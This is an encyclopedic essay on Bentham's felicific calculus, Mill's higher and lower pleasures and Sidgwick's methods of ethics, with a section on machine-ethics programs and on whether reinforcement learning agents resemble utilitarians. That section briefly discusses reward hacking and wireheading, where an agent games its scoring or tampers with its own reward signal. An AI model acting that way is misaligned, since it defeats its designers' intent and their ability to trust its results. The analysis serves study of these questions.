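# Classical utilitarianism: Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, and their use in AI ethics and safety

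## Bentham's principle of utility and his procedure for adding up pleasure and pain

Classical utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, with everyone's pleasure and pain counted equally. Three English philosophers gave the theory its classical form. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) trained as a barrister, took one case, and then devoted his life to reforming law and government. He set out the theory in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the son of Bentham's political ally James Mill, defended and revised it in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), who taught at Cambridge, examined it more closely than either of them in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

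According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, Bentham found the idea of utility in 1769 in the writings of David Hume, Claude-Adrien Helvétius and Cesare Beccaria. He coined the word "utilitarian" in 1781 while writing down a dream in which he had founded a sect of that name.

The theory has four parts. Only the consequences of an act decide whether it is right. Only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, a view called hedonism. Amounts of pleasure and pain add up, so a large gain to one person can outweigh a smaller loss to another. Finally, equal amounts count equally, whoever feels them. A person can accept some of these parts and reject others. Someone might hold that only consequences matter and still think knowledge good in itself, or might accept hedonism and care only about his own pleasure.

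### The principle of utility

Bentham defines the principle of utility as the principle that approves or disapproves of an action according to its apparent tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of "the party whose interest is in question". It applies to acts of government as well as private acts. The party can be a whole community, which Bentham calls a "fictitious body" made up of its members, and whose interest he takes to be the sum of theirs. He introduces this sum in chapter I, before he offers any method for calculating it.

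Utility in this sense is the tendency of an act or a thing to produce pleasure or prevent pain. Decision theorists later used the word for a number that represents a preference ordering, and confusion between the two senses matters for the arguments about machines below. Bentham himself grew unhappy with the word, complaining in a note of 1822 that it does not clearly bring to mind pleasure and pain, or the number of people affected. In the same note he recorded a newer name for the principle of utility, the greatest happiness principle.

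The definition does not restrict the party to human beings. Bentham planned a section on cruelty to animals for his penal code, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his test for deciding which beings count. He asked "can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk. This test follows from hedonism, because if pain is what is bad, it is bad for any creature that can feel it.

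### The seven circumstances and the order of summing

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* Bentham turns the principle into a procedure, which later writers named the felicific calculus. He lists seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or less in value:

- intensity, how strong the feeling is
- duration, how long it lasts
- certainty, how likely it is to occur
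- propinquity, how near it is in time
- fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow it
- purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow it
- extent, the number of people it reaches

Bentham values a pleasure taken by itself only by its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity. Fecundity and purity, he says, are "scarcely to be deemed properties of the pleasure". They describe the act that produced the pleasure and what else that act will bring about. For example, a headache after an evening's drinking does not make the drinking less pleasant while it lasts. The headache is a separate pain, with its own intensity and duration, and is counted separately in the account of the act. Marking the evening down for impurity and also subtracting the headache would count the headache twice.

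Bentham starts with one of the people whom the act affects most directly. He records the value of each pleasure that the act first produces for that person, then each first pain, each later pleasure and each later pain. The later entries account for fecundity and purity. He adds up the pleasures and the pains separately, and the difference is the tendency of the act for that person. He does the same for everybody else concerned. Then he totals the balances of those for whom the act is good on the whole, totals the balances of those for whom it is bad, and takes the difference between the two totals.

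Leaving nearness in time aside for the moment, the value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ± pᵢⱼ × Iᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where *i* runs over persons and *j* over the experiences that the act may cause each of them, *p* is probability, *I* intensity and *d* duration, with a plus sign for pleasures and a minus sign for pains. Extent needs no factor of its own, since it is just the number of persons in the outer sum.

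Suppose a woman is choosing between a loud party for herself and a quiet dinner with her neighbour and, for simplicity, that her choice affects only the two of them. Intensity is measured on an invented scale and duration in hours.

| Option | Person | First effect (p × I × d) | Later effect (p × I × d) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Host | enjoyment: 0.75 × 8 × 4 = +24 | hangover: 0.6 × 2 × 5 = −6 | +18 |
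| Party | Neighbour | lost sleep: 1 × 2 × 3 = −6 | tired at work: 0.5 × 1 × 8 = −4 | −10 |
| Dinner | Host | enjoyment: 1 × 3 × 3 = +9 | later visits: 0.5 × 2 × 2 = +2 | +11 |
| Dinner | Neighbour | enjoyment: 1 × 2 × 3 = +6 | later visits: 0.5 × 2 × 2 = +2 | +8 |

If we count only the first effects, the party scores 18 and the dinner 15. When we add the later effects, the party's total falls to 8 and the dinner's rises to 19.

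The party still has a positive total, and scholars disagree about what Bentham would conclude from that. Anthony Quinton, Marcus Singer and others have read him as calling an act right whenever it produces more pleasure than pain, which would make the party right. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, argues that this reading makes Bentham contradict himself. For Bentham, refraining is itself an act, and one ought to refrain from doing what is wrong. If doing something causes one unit of pain and refraining causes two, both are wrong on Quinton's reading. But if doing it is wrong, one ought to refrain, so refraining cannot be wrong.

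Gustafsson resolves this by reading Bentham as comparing each act with its own omission. An act ought to be done if doing it leaves a better balance than not doing it. If the party isn't held, the dinner will be, and the dinner's 19 is higher than the party's 8, so holding the party is wrong. This standard differs in form from what philosophers now call act utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no available alternative would produce a greater total of well-being. G. E. Moore stated a version of act utilitarianism in 1912, comparing an act with all its alternatives at once. Gustafsson argues that the two standards sometimes give different verdicts on single acts, but that anyone who avoids all wrongdoing by Bentham's standard will still follow the course that produces the most happiness.

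### Units, persons and time

The arithmetic in the example is exact, but the inputs are made up. If the intensity of the host's enjoyment were 12 instead of 8, the party would total 20, which is more than the dinner. Clocks measure duration, and probability has a scale from 0 to 1, but intensity has no unit, so nobody could tell her which figure is correct.

Bentham knew that intensity is hard to measure. *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* (Warke, 2000) cites his *Codification Proposal* of 1822, where he writes that intensity is "not susceptible of precise expression" and claims that the other dimensions are. The problem already appears in chapter IV, where his best evidence that ordinary people calculate in this way leaves out intensity. His example is the price of a landed estate, which rises and falls with the length of the tenure, its certainty and how soon it begins. Intensity,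 he adds, "is never thought of", because it depends on what use each owner will make of the land.

In manuscripts cited in *Bentham on Mensuration* (Quinn, 2013), Bentham observes that money divides into countable parts, while pleasure and pain do not, and he proposes money as the measure even of pleasures it did not cause. But money measures pleasure poorly because, as Bentham also noted, each further pound adds less happiness than the one before, so the same sum represents different amounts of pleasure for a rich man and a poor man.

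Adding happiness across people is harder still. The economist Ken Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Bentham as saying that "one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness", and that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, reports that Bentham also called the additivity of happiness a "fictitious postulatum". A postulate is an assumption made without proof so that reasoning can begin. Bentham seems to have thought the sum was, strictly speaking, a fiction, and to have kept using it rather than give up the procedure.

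Modern utility theory does not remove the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. The method John von Neumann devised in the 1940s assigns 0 to a person's worst outcome and 100 to the best. An outcome is worth 75 if the person is indifferent between it and a lottery ticket with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst. This gives each person a scale, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In Binmore's analogy, comparing two people's raw scores is like judging which of two rooms is warmer without knowing whether their thermometers use the same degrees.

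In an example of Warke's, two friends, Ben and Geri, must choose together between two photography exhibitions, one of which some visitors would find impious. Warke gives each friend weights for how strongly they respond to beauty, company and impiety, and scales each friend's weights to add up to one. He takes this to capture Bentham's maxim "Everybody to tell for one, nobody for more than one". The impious exhibition is worth 6.8 to Ben and 7.2 to Geri, and the other is worth 9 to Ben and 6 to Geri, so the inoffensive one wins by 15 to 14. But if Geri feels everything twice as strongly as Ben does, her figures become 14.4 and 12, and the impious exhibition wins by 21.2 to 21. Scaling everyone to the same total is a decision about fairness, and it may hide a real difference in how much people feel, which Bentham's procedure gives no way to detect.

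Bentham also lists propinquity, or nearness in time, but gives it no weight in chapter IV. Gustafsson uses the *Codification Proposal* to reconstruct the full value of a pleasure as intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt), where *t* is the number of years until the pleasure occurs and *r* is a yearly discount rate. Bentham illustrates discounting with interest at 5 per cent, at which a pleasure twenty years away would count for about 37 per cent as much as the same pleasure today. He says the right rate is not zero but never specifies it. Sidgwick later argued that distance in time alone should make no difference.

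Bentham writes that people should not be expected to follow the full procedure strictly before every moral judgment or every act of a legislature or court. He adds that it "may, however, be always kept in view", and that the closer people come to it, the more exact they will be. For most purposes he was content with what experience teaches about the general tendencies of kinds of action. Philosophers now distinguish between a criterion, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method a person should use when choosing. In these terms, the sum of pleasures and pains is Bentham's criterion, and he recommends it as a decision procedure only as an ideal to approximate.

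### Jeremy, a program for moral arithmetic

Gustafsson calls the steps of chapter IV an "algorithm", and some researchers have treated them as one. The most literal attempt came from machine ethics, which *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) describes as concerned with making the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, rather than the ethics of how people use them. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, working with Chris Armen, began with a program called Jeremy. It implemented what they called hedonistic act utilitarianism, which they chose because it was the one theory that plainly tried to make ethics computable.

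Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it works. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three levels of likelihood. The user repeats this for each person and each action under consideration. The program converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each action it computes

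net pleasure = Σ (pleasure level × likelihood), over all persons affected

and displays the action with the highest total, or several if they tie.

If the host in the earlier example rates her party very pleasurable for herself and somewhat displeasurable for the neighbour, both very likely, it scores 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. The dinner, somewhat pleasurable for both, scores 1.6 and wins again. Jeremy uses far less information than Bentham's procedure, since one rating has to cover intensity, duration and any later effects the user happens to think of, and nearness in time is left out. The scales are also very short. Agony can score no lower than −2, so three people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased (2.4 in all) outweigh one person who is very likely to be in agony (−1.6). A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance is counted as if the chance were one in five. Finer scales would ease both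 problems, but the user would still be guessing the numbers. Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version might follow the theory better than a person does, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. But they added that it would need the same data as a person, and the difficulties with Bentham's procedure all lie in getting that data.

The team judged the theory consistent, complete and capable of being made practical, but dropped it because they held that its verdicts conflict with the intuitions of most ethicists. They objected that it permits violating one person's rights whenever that produces more net good, as in killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. (The word "important" is odd, since Bentham gives nobody's pleasure extra weight for rank.) Anderson and Anderson add that justice depends on what people deserve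 for their past conduct, which a sum of future consequences leaves out.

They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties, so the team used machine learning to derive a rule from cases. Their system, MedEthEx, dealt with a doctor whose patient refuses treatment, a dilemma that involves three duties and has 18 possible cases. The program used the right answers to four cases to produce a rule that covered the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would mean any harm to the patient or a severe loss of benefit.

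The new design kept some of Bentham's measures. The level at which a duty counts depends on the intensity and duration of its satisfaction or violation, and on the number of people affected. But Jeremy derived its answers from a theory, while MedEthEx derived them from cases on which medical ethicists already agreed. That restriction is sensible for a hospital adviser, but it offers no help where the experts disagree, whereas a theory like Bentham's would at least give an answer.

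In *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, Majot and Yampolskiy propose Bentham's calculus as a working ethics for artificial agents. They suggest building synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy into the agents to make the calculation possible.

### Does reinforcement learning make a machine utilitarian?

The Andersons chose utilitarianism and wrote it into a program, but Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that many AI researchers adopt it without choosing to. Her argument concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time.

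Roff argues that a learning agent, like a utilitarian, tries to maximise the good and in effect judges a present act by the future good it leads to. Defining "good" in terms of itself would be circular, so each needs a non-moral signal to stand for it, with pleasure and pain serving for the utilitarian and reward for the agent. Roff concludes that the agent is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, and that familiar objections to utilitarianism should therefore reappear as safety problems. Her examples include harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring highly in a way the designer did not intend) and wireheading (an agent tampering with its own reward signal).

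It helps to write the agent's goal beside Bentham's sum. In the usual formulation the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones. Much of this is familiar. There is a sum, probability enters through the expectation, and γ does the work of propinquity. But the *r*'s need not measure pleasure, and there is no sum over persons.

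Reward need not represent pleasure, since a designer can attach it to winning at chess, keeping a room at 20 degrees or even causing pain. Roff is right that the mathematical notion of utility descends from Bentham's, but wrong that it keeps the same content. In the modern theory, as Binmore explains it, utility summarizes what someone consistently chooses, whatever their reasons. It describes a greedy man and a saint who would give away his shirt equally well, and does not imply that either is a hedonist.

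The more serious gap in Roff's comparison is the missing sum over persons. In her illustration, a woman works out which of three actions "will give her the most pleasure" and does it. Roff also imagines someone who jumps a queue because his own time seems worth more to him. Both are egoists. An act utilitarian in the queue would have to count the delay to everyone behind him. Roff says that utilitarianism is not a doctrine of egoism, and later concedes that the learning agent has no moral sentiments and is not inherently social, but she keeps the comparison anyway.

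The safety problems look different once Bentham's sum includes other people. Roff treats wireheading as the machine version of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine" that would give its user any experiences he liked, and says a utility maximiser would plug in. An agent that cares only about its own reward signal would, but a utilitarian surgeon would have to think of her patients first. If everyone could plug in and nobody needed looking after, hedonism would recommend it for all, which remains a fair objection to hedonism. Side effects don't fit the parallel with utilitarianism any better. They arise when a reward covers only one aspect of the world, whereas Bentham's sum is meant to include every pleasure and pain an act causes, to anyone.

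A designer could define the reward as the total well-being of everyone affected. The agent would then have a recognisably utilitarian goal, with all the measurement problems from chapter IV, but the utilitarianism would come from the designer's choice of reward. Roff has good grounds for insisting that this choice is never neutral, and that terms like "value function" make it easy to forget that anyone made it.

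Bentham notoriously held that the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as poetry if it gives equal pleasure. Roff likens the contented push-pin player to an agent that has found a loophole in its scoring, and this comparison of hers does hold up well. The player has all the pleasure, and the agent all the reward, that the calculation requires, so anyone who objects has to appeal to something outside the calculation. Mill thought that the pleasures themselves could provide grounds for objecting, if they were ranked by quality as well as quantity.

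## Mill on higher and lower pleasures

In *Utilitarianism*, published in a magazine in 1861 and as a book in 1863, one of the charges Mill answered was his contemporaries' claim that utilitarianism was a doctrine fit only for swine. Centuries earlier, opponents of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who also held that pleasure is the highest good, had said the same of his doctrine.

Bentham's remark about push-pin and poetry had given critics something to quote. In Mill's version, push-pin is as good as poetry if the two give equal pleasure. The Classical Utilitarianism Web Site, introducing *The Rationale of Reward*, calls this a charitable misquotation. Bentham wrote more bluntly in that book that, "prejudice apart", the game is "of equal value" with music and poetry. His next sentence, which the essay collection *Bentham and the Arts* (2020) also quotes, adds that if push-pin gives more pleasure,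 it is more valuable than either. He argued that everyone can play push-pin while few people relish poetry, and that the game's pleasures are innocent while poets deceive. These reasons concern extent and purity, two of the seven circumstances in his procedure for measuring pleasure.

Mill begins with the Epicureans' reply that their critics are the ones who degrade human nature, because they assume that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. Earlier utilitarians also argued that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill thinks they proved their case, but it depends on circumstances and would fail if a pig's pleasures could be made cheap, safe and lasting. He therefore takes what he calls "higher ground" and holds that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, with some kinds more valuable in themselves than others.

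### The competent judges

Mill's test of quality is which of two pleasures people prefer when they have experienced both and are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying them. He adds that the best judges are also in the habit of observing themselves. Judges must compare the two pleasures, or two whole ways of living, purely as things to enjoy. They have to set aside any feeling that they ought to prefer one, and any further effects, such as impressing friends by choosing poetry.

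Mill says that if all or almost all the judges decidedly prefer one pleasure, it is the more desirable. He then describes a much stronger preference, where the judges would choose the pleasure even knowing that it brings more discontent, and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other" they can enjoy. In that case, he says, its quality so far outweighs quantity that quantity hardly matters.

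If the judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Mill defends this by arguing that we have to compare quantities of pleasure and pain the same way, since the only way to find out which of two pains is more acute is to ask people who have felt both. Bentham had no unit for intensity, and Mill in effect uses a vote instead. But a vote only ranks the pleasures, so even if 90 out of 100 judges prefer poetry, we still don't know how much better poetry is.

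Mill is sure that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if the fool is better satisfied with his life. He distinguishes being happy from being satisfied, which is easy for a creature that can enjoy very little. He concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only one side of the question.

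Many people who know both kinds of pleasure still choose the lower. Mill puts some of these choices down to weakness of will, just as people ruin their health for small indulgences while knowing that health is the greater good. Others loved poetry when they were young and gave it up for good. Mill believes they had already lost the ability to enjoy it, because that capacity is "a very tender plant" that dies if a person's work and company don't keep it in use. This is surely true of some people, but it makes his claim that competent judges prefer the higher pleasures hard to refute, since he can treat a settled preference for push-pin as a sign that the person is no longer a competent judge.

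### Two ways of counting quality

Mill never says how to count quality when adding up pleasures. A higher pleasure might get a larger weight, or even the smallest amount of it might outweigh any amount of a lower pleasure. Philosophers call the second view lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Suppose an hour of poetry contains 4 units of higher pleasure and an hour of push-pin contains 3 units of lower pleasure. On the weighted reading, each unit of higher pleasure might count five times as much as a unit of lower pleasure. On the lexical reading, we total the two kinds separately, compare the higher pleasures first, and compare the lower ones only to break a tie.

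| Option | Bentham's total | Weighted total | Lexical pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of poetry | 4 | 20 | (4, 0) |
| Six hours of push-pin | 18 | 18 | (0, 18) |
| Ten hours of push-pin | 30 | 30 | (0, 30) |

The poetry ranks below both sessions of push-pin on Bentham's total. It ranks above the six-hour session but below the ten-hour one when the weight is applied. On the lexical reading, it ranks above a session of any length.

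No choice of weight turns the lexical reading into an ordinary total. If the weight is a finite number *w*, the hour of poetry is worth 4*w*, and anything over 4*w*/3 hours of push-pin is worth more. Even with a weight of a million, 1,333,334 hours of push-pin outweigh the hour of poetry. If the weight is infinite, an hour of poetry and a year of it have the same total, because both are worth infinity.

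If amounts of pleasure vary continuously, no formula can combine the amounts of higher and lower pleasure into one number that preserves the lexical ranking. Each amount *h* of higher pleasure would need its own interval of the number line for the options from (*h*, 0) to (*h*, 1). These intervals could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible values of *h* than there are fractions. A lexical utilitarian therefore has to track the two amounts separately, and the amount of lower pleasure will almost never affect a decision. If probabilities are included, as in Bentham's account, a one-in-a-million chance of an hour's poetry outranks the certainty of any amount of push-pin.

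Scholars disagree about which view was Mill's. Riley (2008), in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?*, defends the lexical reading and calls the superiority of higher pleasures infinite. Millgram points to a motive Mill had for the lexical view. Mill insisted that liberty outweighs any amount of the goods people might gain by giving it up, and he had no other way to rank one good above others like this. Saunders (2011), in *Reinterpreting the Form of Qualitative Hedonism Advanced by J.S. Mill*, sees no reason to assume that higher pleasures always win. He also denies that quality is extra quantity, so a fixed weight is only a rough model of his view.

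Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, points out a qualification in Mill's wording. Mill's judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower one "which their nature is capable of", and that quantity is limited. If an hour of poetry is worth a million hours of push-pin, outweighing it would take about 152 years of play, which is longer than any single life but possible for a few people between them. So this passage, taken alone, does not commit Mill to saying that one person's poetry outweighs the lower pleasures of any number of other people. The difference is large for a utilitarian, who adds up pleasures across people.

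The lexical reading also gives strange results within one life. In an example that Beaumont adapts from Elizabeth Anderson, the first life is full of the pleasure of books but has no dessert, the second has dessert but no books, and the third has slightly less of the pleasure of books and all of the dessert. If the lives score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (99, 100) for books and dessert, the lexical reading ranks the first highest, though most people would choose the third.

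Beaumont answers that Mill was ranking "modes of existence", meaning whole ways of life and the enjoyment people take in them. Reading a little less and eating more dessert is a choice within one mode of existence. The ranking applies to the choice between a life that includes reading and a life without the capacity for it. This interpretation fits Mill's examples of becoming a pig or a fool, and it makes the strong preference believable. But it leaves Mill with less to say about push-pin and poetry, since most people who choose between them can enjoy both and will remain able to.

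### Does quality collapse into quantity?

Suppose the judges prefer poetry to push-pin. If they prefer it because it is more pleasant, Bentham's sum already counts the extra pleasure. If they prefer it for some other reason, then something besides pleasure is good in itself, which hedonists deny. Either way, Mill seems to have added nothing that a hedonist can accept.

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, accepts the first alternative. He argues that all pleasures share the property of pleasantness, so a person who wants only pleasure must always prefer the more pleasant one. He thinks this can explain much of what people mean when they call a pleasure inferior, since that pleasure may be mixed with pain, lead to pain later, or be a strong sensation that is less pleasant than a subtle one. But anyone who ranks a pleasure higher because it is nobler, even though it is less pleasant, is using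 a "non-hedonistic ground of preference".

Later in the book, Sidgwick asks what such a person really prefers. Only the person who has a feeling can tell how pleasant it is, but other people can also judge whether it is refined or elevated. He concludes that refinement belongs to the circumstances in which the feeling arises. When he considers a feeling apart from its circumstances and effects, he can find nothing to prefer in it except its pleasantness.

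Some of Mill's defenders accept that a pleasure's quality is a matter of its quantity. According to *Qualities of Pleasure* (West, 2009), they support this reading with Mill's other writings. The reading keeps him a hedonist, but it is hard to reconcile with *Utilitarianism*, where he says that the judges find higher pleasures preferable in kind, "apart from the question of intensity".

David Brink instead reads Mill as a perfectionist, someone who thinks a good life consists in developing and using one's capacities. On this reading, it makes sense to prefer Socrates's life whether or not it is more pleasant. According to *Mill's Progressive Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brink does not call his case conclusive, and he finds three different accounts of happiness in Mill. The perfectionist reading also has a serious drawback. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John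 Stuart Mill* points out that Mill made hedonism the distinguishing mark of utilitarianism, so if he was not a hedonist, he was not a utilitarian by his own definition.

Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, tries to show that Mill can avoid both results. He is replying to G. E. Moore, who compared pleasure to colour and argued that if colour were the only thing worth having, nobody could have a reason to prefer red to blue unless red were more of a colour. Fletcher answers that quality may be part of what a pleasure is, just as intensity is. One pleasure could then be better than another of equal intensity and length without being "more of a pleasure".

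Fletcher also borrows Moore's own idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. For example, a pleasure might be worth 5, and using a faculty, higher or lower, might be worth 0 by itself. When the pleasure comes from using a higher faculty, the whole could still be worth 10, while the same pleasure from a lower faculty would form a whole worth only 5. Fletcher does not suggest that Mill had this in mind.

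Fletcher set out to show only that Mill need not be contradicting himself, and he succeeds, though he allows that the theory may still be unmotivated and false. But the version with wholes keeps very little of hedonism, because the additional 5 comes from the use of the faculty and not from how anything feels. The version that puts quality inside the pleasure is closer to Mill, but its defenders still have to meet Sidgwick's challenge by identifying a feature of the feeling itself that makes it better without making it more pleasant. Mill weakens his case when he explains people's refusal to become fools by pride, the love of liberty and, above all, "a sense of dignity". He counts dignity as part of happiness, but a person who refuses out of dignity seems to care about what he would become as well as how he would feel.

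### Can anyone judge both kinds fairly?

Mill's test resembles Plato's argument that the philosopher's life is more pleasant than the sensualist's because the philosopher has tried both kinds of pleasure and prefers his own. Sidgwick called this argument "palpably inadequate", since the philosopher may by nature enjoy sensual pleasures less than other people do.

Mill tries to guard against this by requiring judges to be equally capable of both enjoyments. But if a judge finds push-pin dull, neither he nor anyone else can tell whether the game offers little pleasure or he has little talent for enjoying it. Mill also applies the requirement mostly in one direction, disqualifying people who have lost their taste for poetry but not mentioning scholars who have lost their taste for games. Socrates may once have been foolish, but he had never experienced a pig's pleasures, so he could not compare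 them with his own. Mill gives no way to tell whether a majority of educated judges is reporting a real difference between pleasures or expressing the prejudice that Bentham wanted to set aside.

### Rules and the sailor's almanac

Even a settled ranking of pleasures would not help someone who has only a minute to decide. Critics complained that there is no time before acting to work out the effects on everyone's happiness. Mill answers that there has been plenty of time, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species". People have long since learned that murder and theft make others miserable, so nobody tempted to steal has to work this out again. Mill compares this to sailors, who go to sea with the astronomical calculations already done in the *Nautical Almanac*.

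What Mill calls secondary principles, such as the rules against lying and stealing, come from inherited beliefs about the effects of actions. He thinks people should ordinarily follow these principles and turn to the principle of utility itself only when two of them conflict. A lie, for example, may get someone out of an embarrassment, but it also weakens the liar's own regard for truth and other people's ability to trust what anyone says. So much depends on that trust that the lie is rarely justified. Mill allows exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, but he wants people to recognise them openly and define their limits so that they don't spread.

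Mill's comparison of moral rules to an almanac makes the rules seem somewhat more reliable than they are. Astronomers compute an almanac from a tested theory, while moral rules have grown out of custom, and Mill himself says that the accepted code has no divine authority and needs a great deal of correction. He also expects people to follow some rules more strictly than a sailor follows an almanac. A sailor would ignore his almanac if he knew it was wrong about tonight's stars, but Mill thinks a person should refrain from certain acts even if the results in the particular case might be good, because the acts belong to a class that would do harm if everyone practised them.

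### The "proof" of the principle of utility

Mill also argues that happiness should be the goal. He says that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense, but he offers considerations that he thinks should persuade a reasonable person. In his view, the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and in the same way the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Mill accepts that people also desire virtue and money for their own sake, but argues that they do so only once these have become part of their happiness. He concludes that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Moore made the standard objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable"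 means worthy of desire, as "detestable" means deserving to be detested, and people can desire bad things. Mill may have meant only that desire is evidence of what is worth desiring, which is a more modest and more defensible claim. Even so, if my happiness is a good to me and yours is a good to you, it does not follow that I have any reason to promote yours. Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism needed a separate argument to supply that reason.

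## Sidgwick's argument for impartiality and its conflict with self-interest

Sidgwick looked for an argument for impartiality in *The Methods of Ethics*, which reached its seventh edition in 1907. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* credits him with setting the agenda for most of the twentieth century's debates between utilitarians and their critics. He wrote the book to examine "methods of ethics", not simply to defend utilitarianism. By a method, he meant any rational procedure for determining what individual people ought to do. Most people mix several methods, and Skelton explains in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics* that for Sidgwick this is why ordinary moral reasoning gives conflicting answers.

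Sidgwick narrows the methods of ethics to three. Under egoism, each person ought to seek the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for himself, and under utilitarianism he ought to seek it for everyone. Intuitionism is the view that we can see that the rules of common-sense morality, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, are right without working out the consequences. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then gets an invitation to go sailing that day. An egoist would ask which choice would make his own life happier in the long run, an intuitionist would ask whether the promise binds him, and a utilitarian would ask which choice would produce the most happiness overall, counting everyone affected.

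Sidgwick treated egoism as a theory about what it is rational to do. He rejected the psychological claim that people always desire their own pleasure, since they want many other things too. An egoist may keep his word and give to charity, provided these habits make his own life happier.

### Why common-sense rules are not axioms

Sidgwick thought that ethics had to start from self-evident truths, which a person who understands them can see to be true without deriving them from anything else. But a belief can feel self-evident and still be wrong, so Sidgwick sets four tests for a proposition of this kind:

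- its terms are clear and precise
- it still seems self-evident after careful reflection
- it is consistent with the other propositions that seem self-evident
- nobody denies it who is as likely to be right as oneself

Careful reflection is meant to reveal when we have mistaken a feeling or habit for insight. Sidgwick compares moral rules with etiquette. People often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, but the only authority for etiquette is the custom of polite society. Some of what we take for moral insight may also rest only on custom.

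Nearly everyone agrees that people ought to keep their promises, but common sense has no settled view of exactly what this means. It is unclear whether a promise binds a man who made it because of a fraud, whether it binds him if circumstances have changed and the person he promised has died and can't release him, or whether it binds him if keeping it would hurt that person. A vague rule fails Sidgwick's test of clarity, but if he adds enough exceptions to make it precise, people stop agreeing about it and it no longer looks self-evident. Gratitude has the same problem, because people are unsure whether to measure what they owe by the size of the benefit or by the giver's effort. After examining justice, truthfulness and the other common duties in this way, Sidgwick concludes that the rules are adequate for practical guidance but cannot serve as axioms.

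Hurka (2014) argues in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that much of this is unfair. Sidgwick treats a clash between two duties as proof that at least one of them needs correcting. But in Ross's theory, which the Andersons later turned into a program, a duty that gives way to a stronger one is still a duty. If a man on his way to meet a friend comes across the victims of an accident, he has a duty to keep his appointment and a stronger duty to help. He can't fulfil both, but the duties don't contradict each other. Sidgwick also complains that nobody can weigh such duties precisely, but he admits that people can't compare pleasures precisely either and doesn't count this against utilitarianism.

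Hurka concedes that vague boundaries are a serious problem. If we can simply see that promises bind us, we ought to be able to see which promises do. So Sidgwick damages the claim that the ordinary rules are self-evident, but he does not show that a promise has no weight of its own, and his argument for utilitarianism needs that stronger conclusion.

### Justice, prudence and benevolence

Sidgwick thinks three principles do pass. All three are abstract, and he warns that none of them directly determines what someone should do in a particular case.

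The principle of justice is that if an act is right for me and wrong for you, our natures or circumstances must differ in some way beyond our being different people. Sidgwick offers this as a stricter version of the Golden Rule, which he finds too loose because someone might want other people's help in doing wrong and be willing to return the favour. The principle only puts the burden of proof on a person who treats others in a way he would complain about if they did the same to him. It does not specify which differences matter.

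The principle of prudence is that a person should care equally about all parts of his life. He may prefer a pleasure today to the same pleasure in ten years because he might not live to enjoy the later one, but not merely because today's comes sooner. This rules out the separate discount for distance in time that Bentham allowed.

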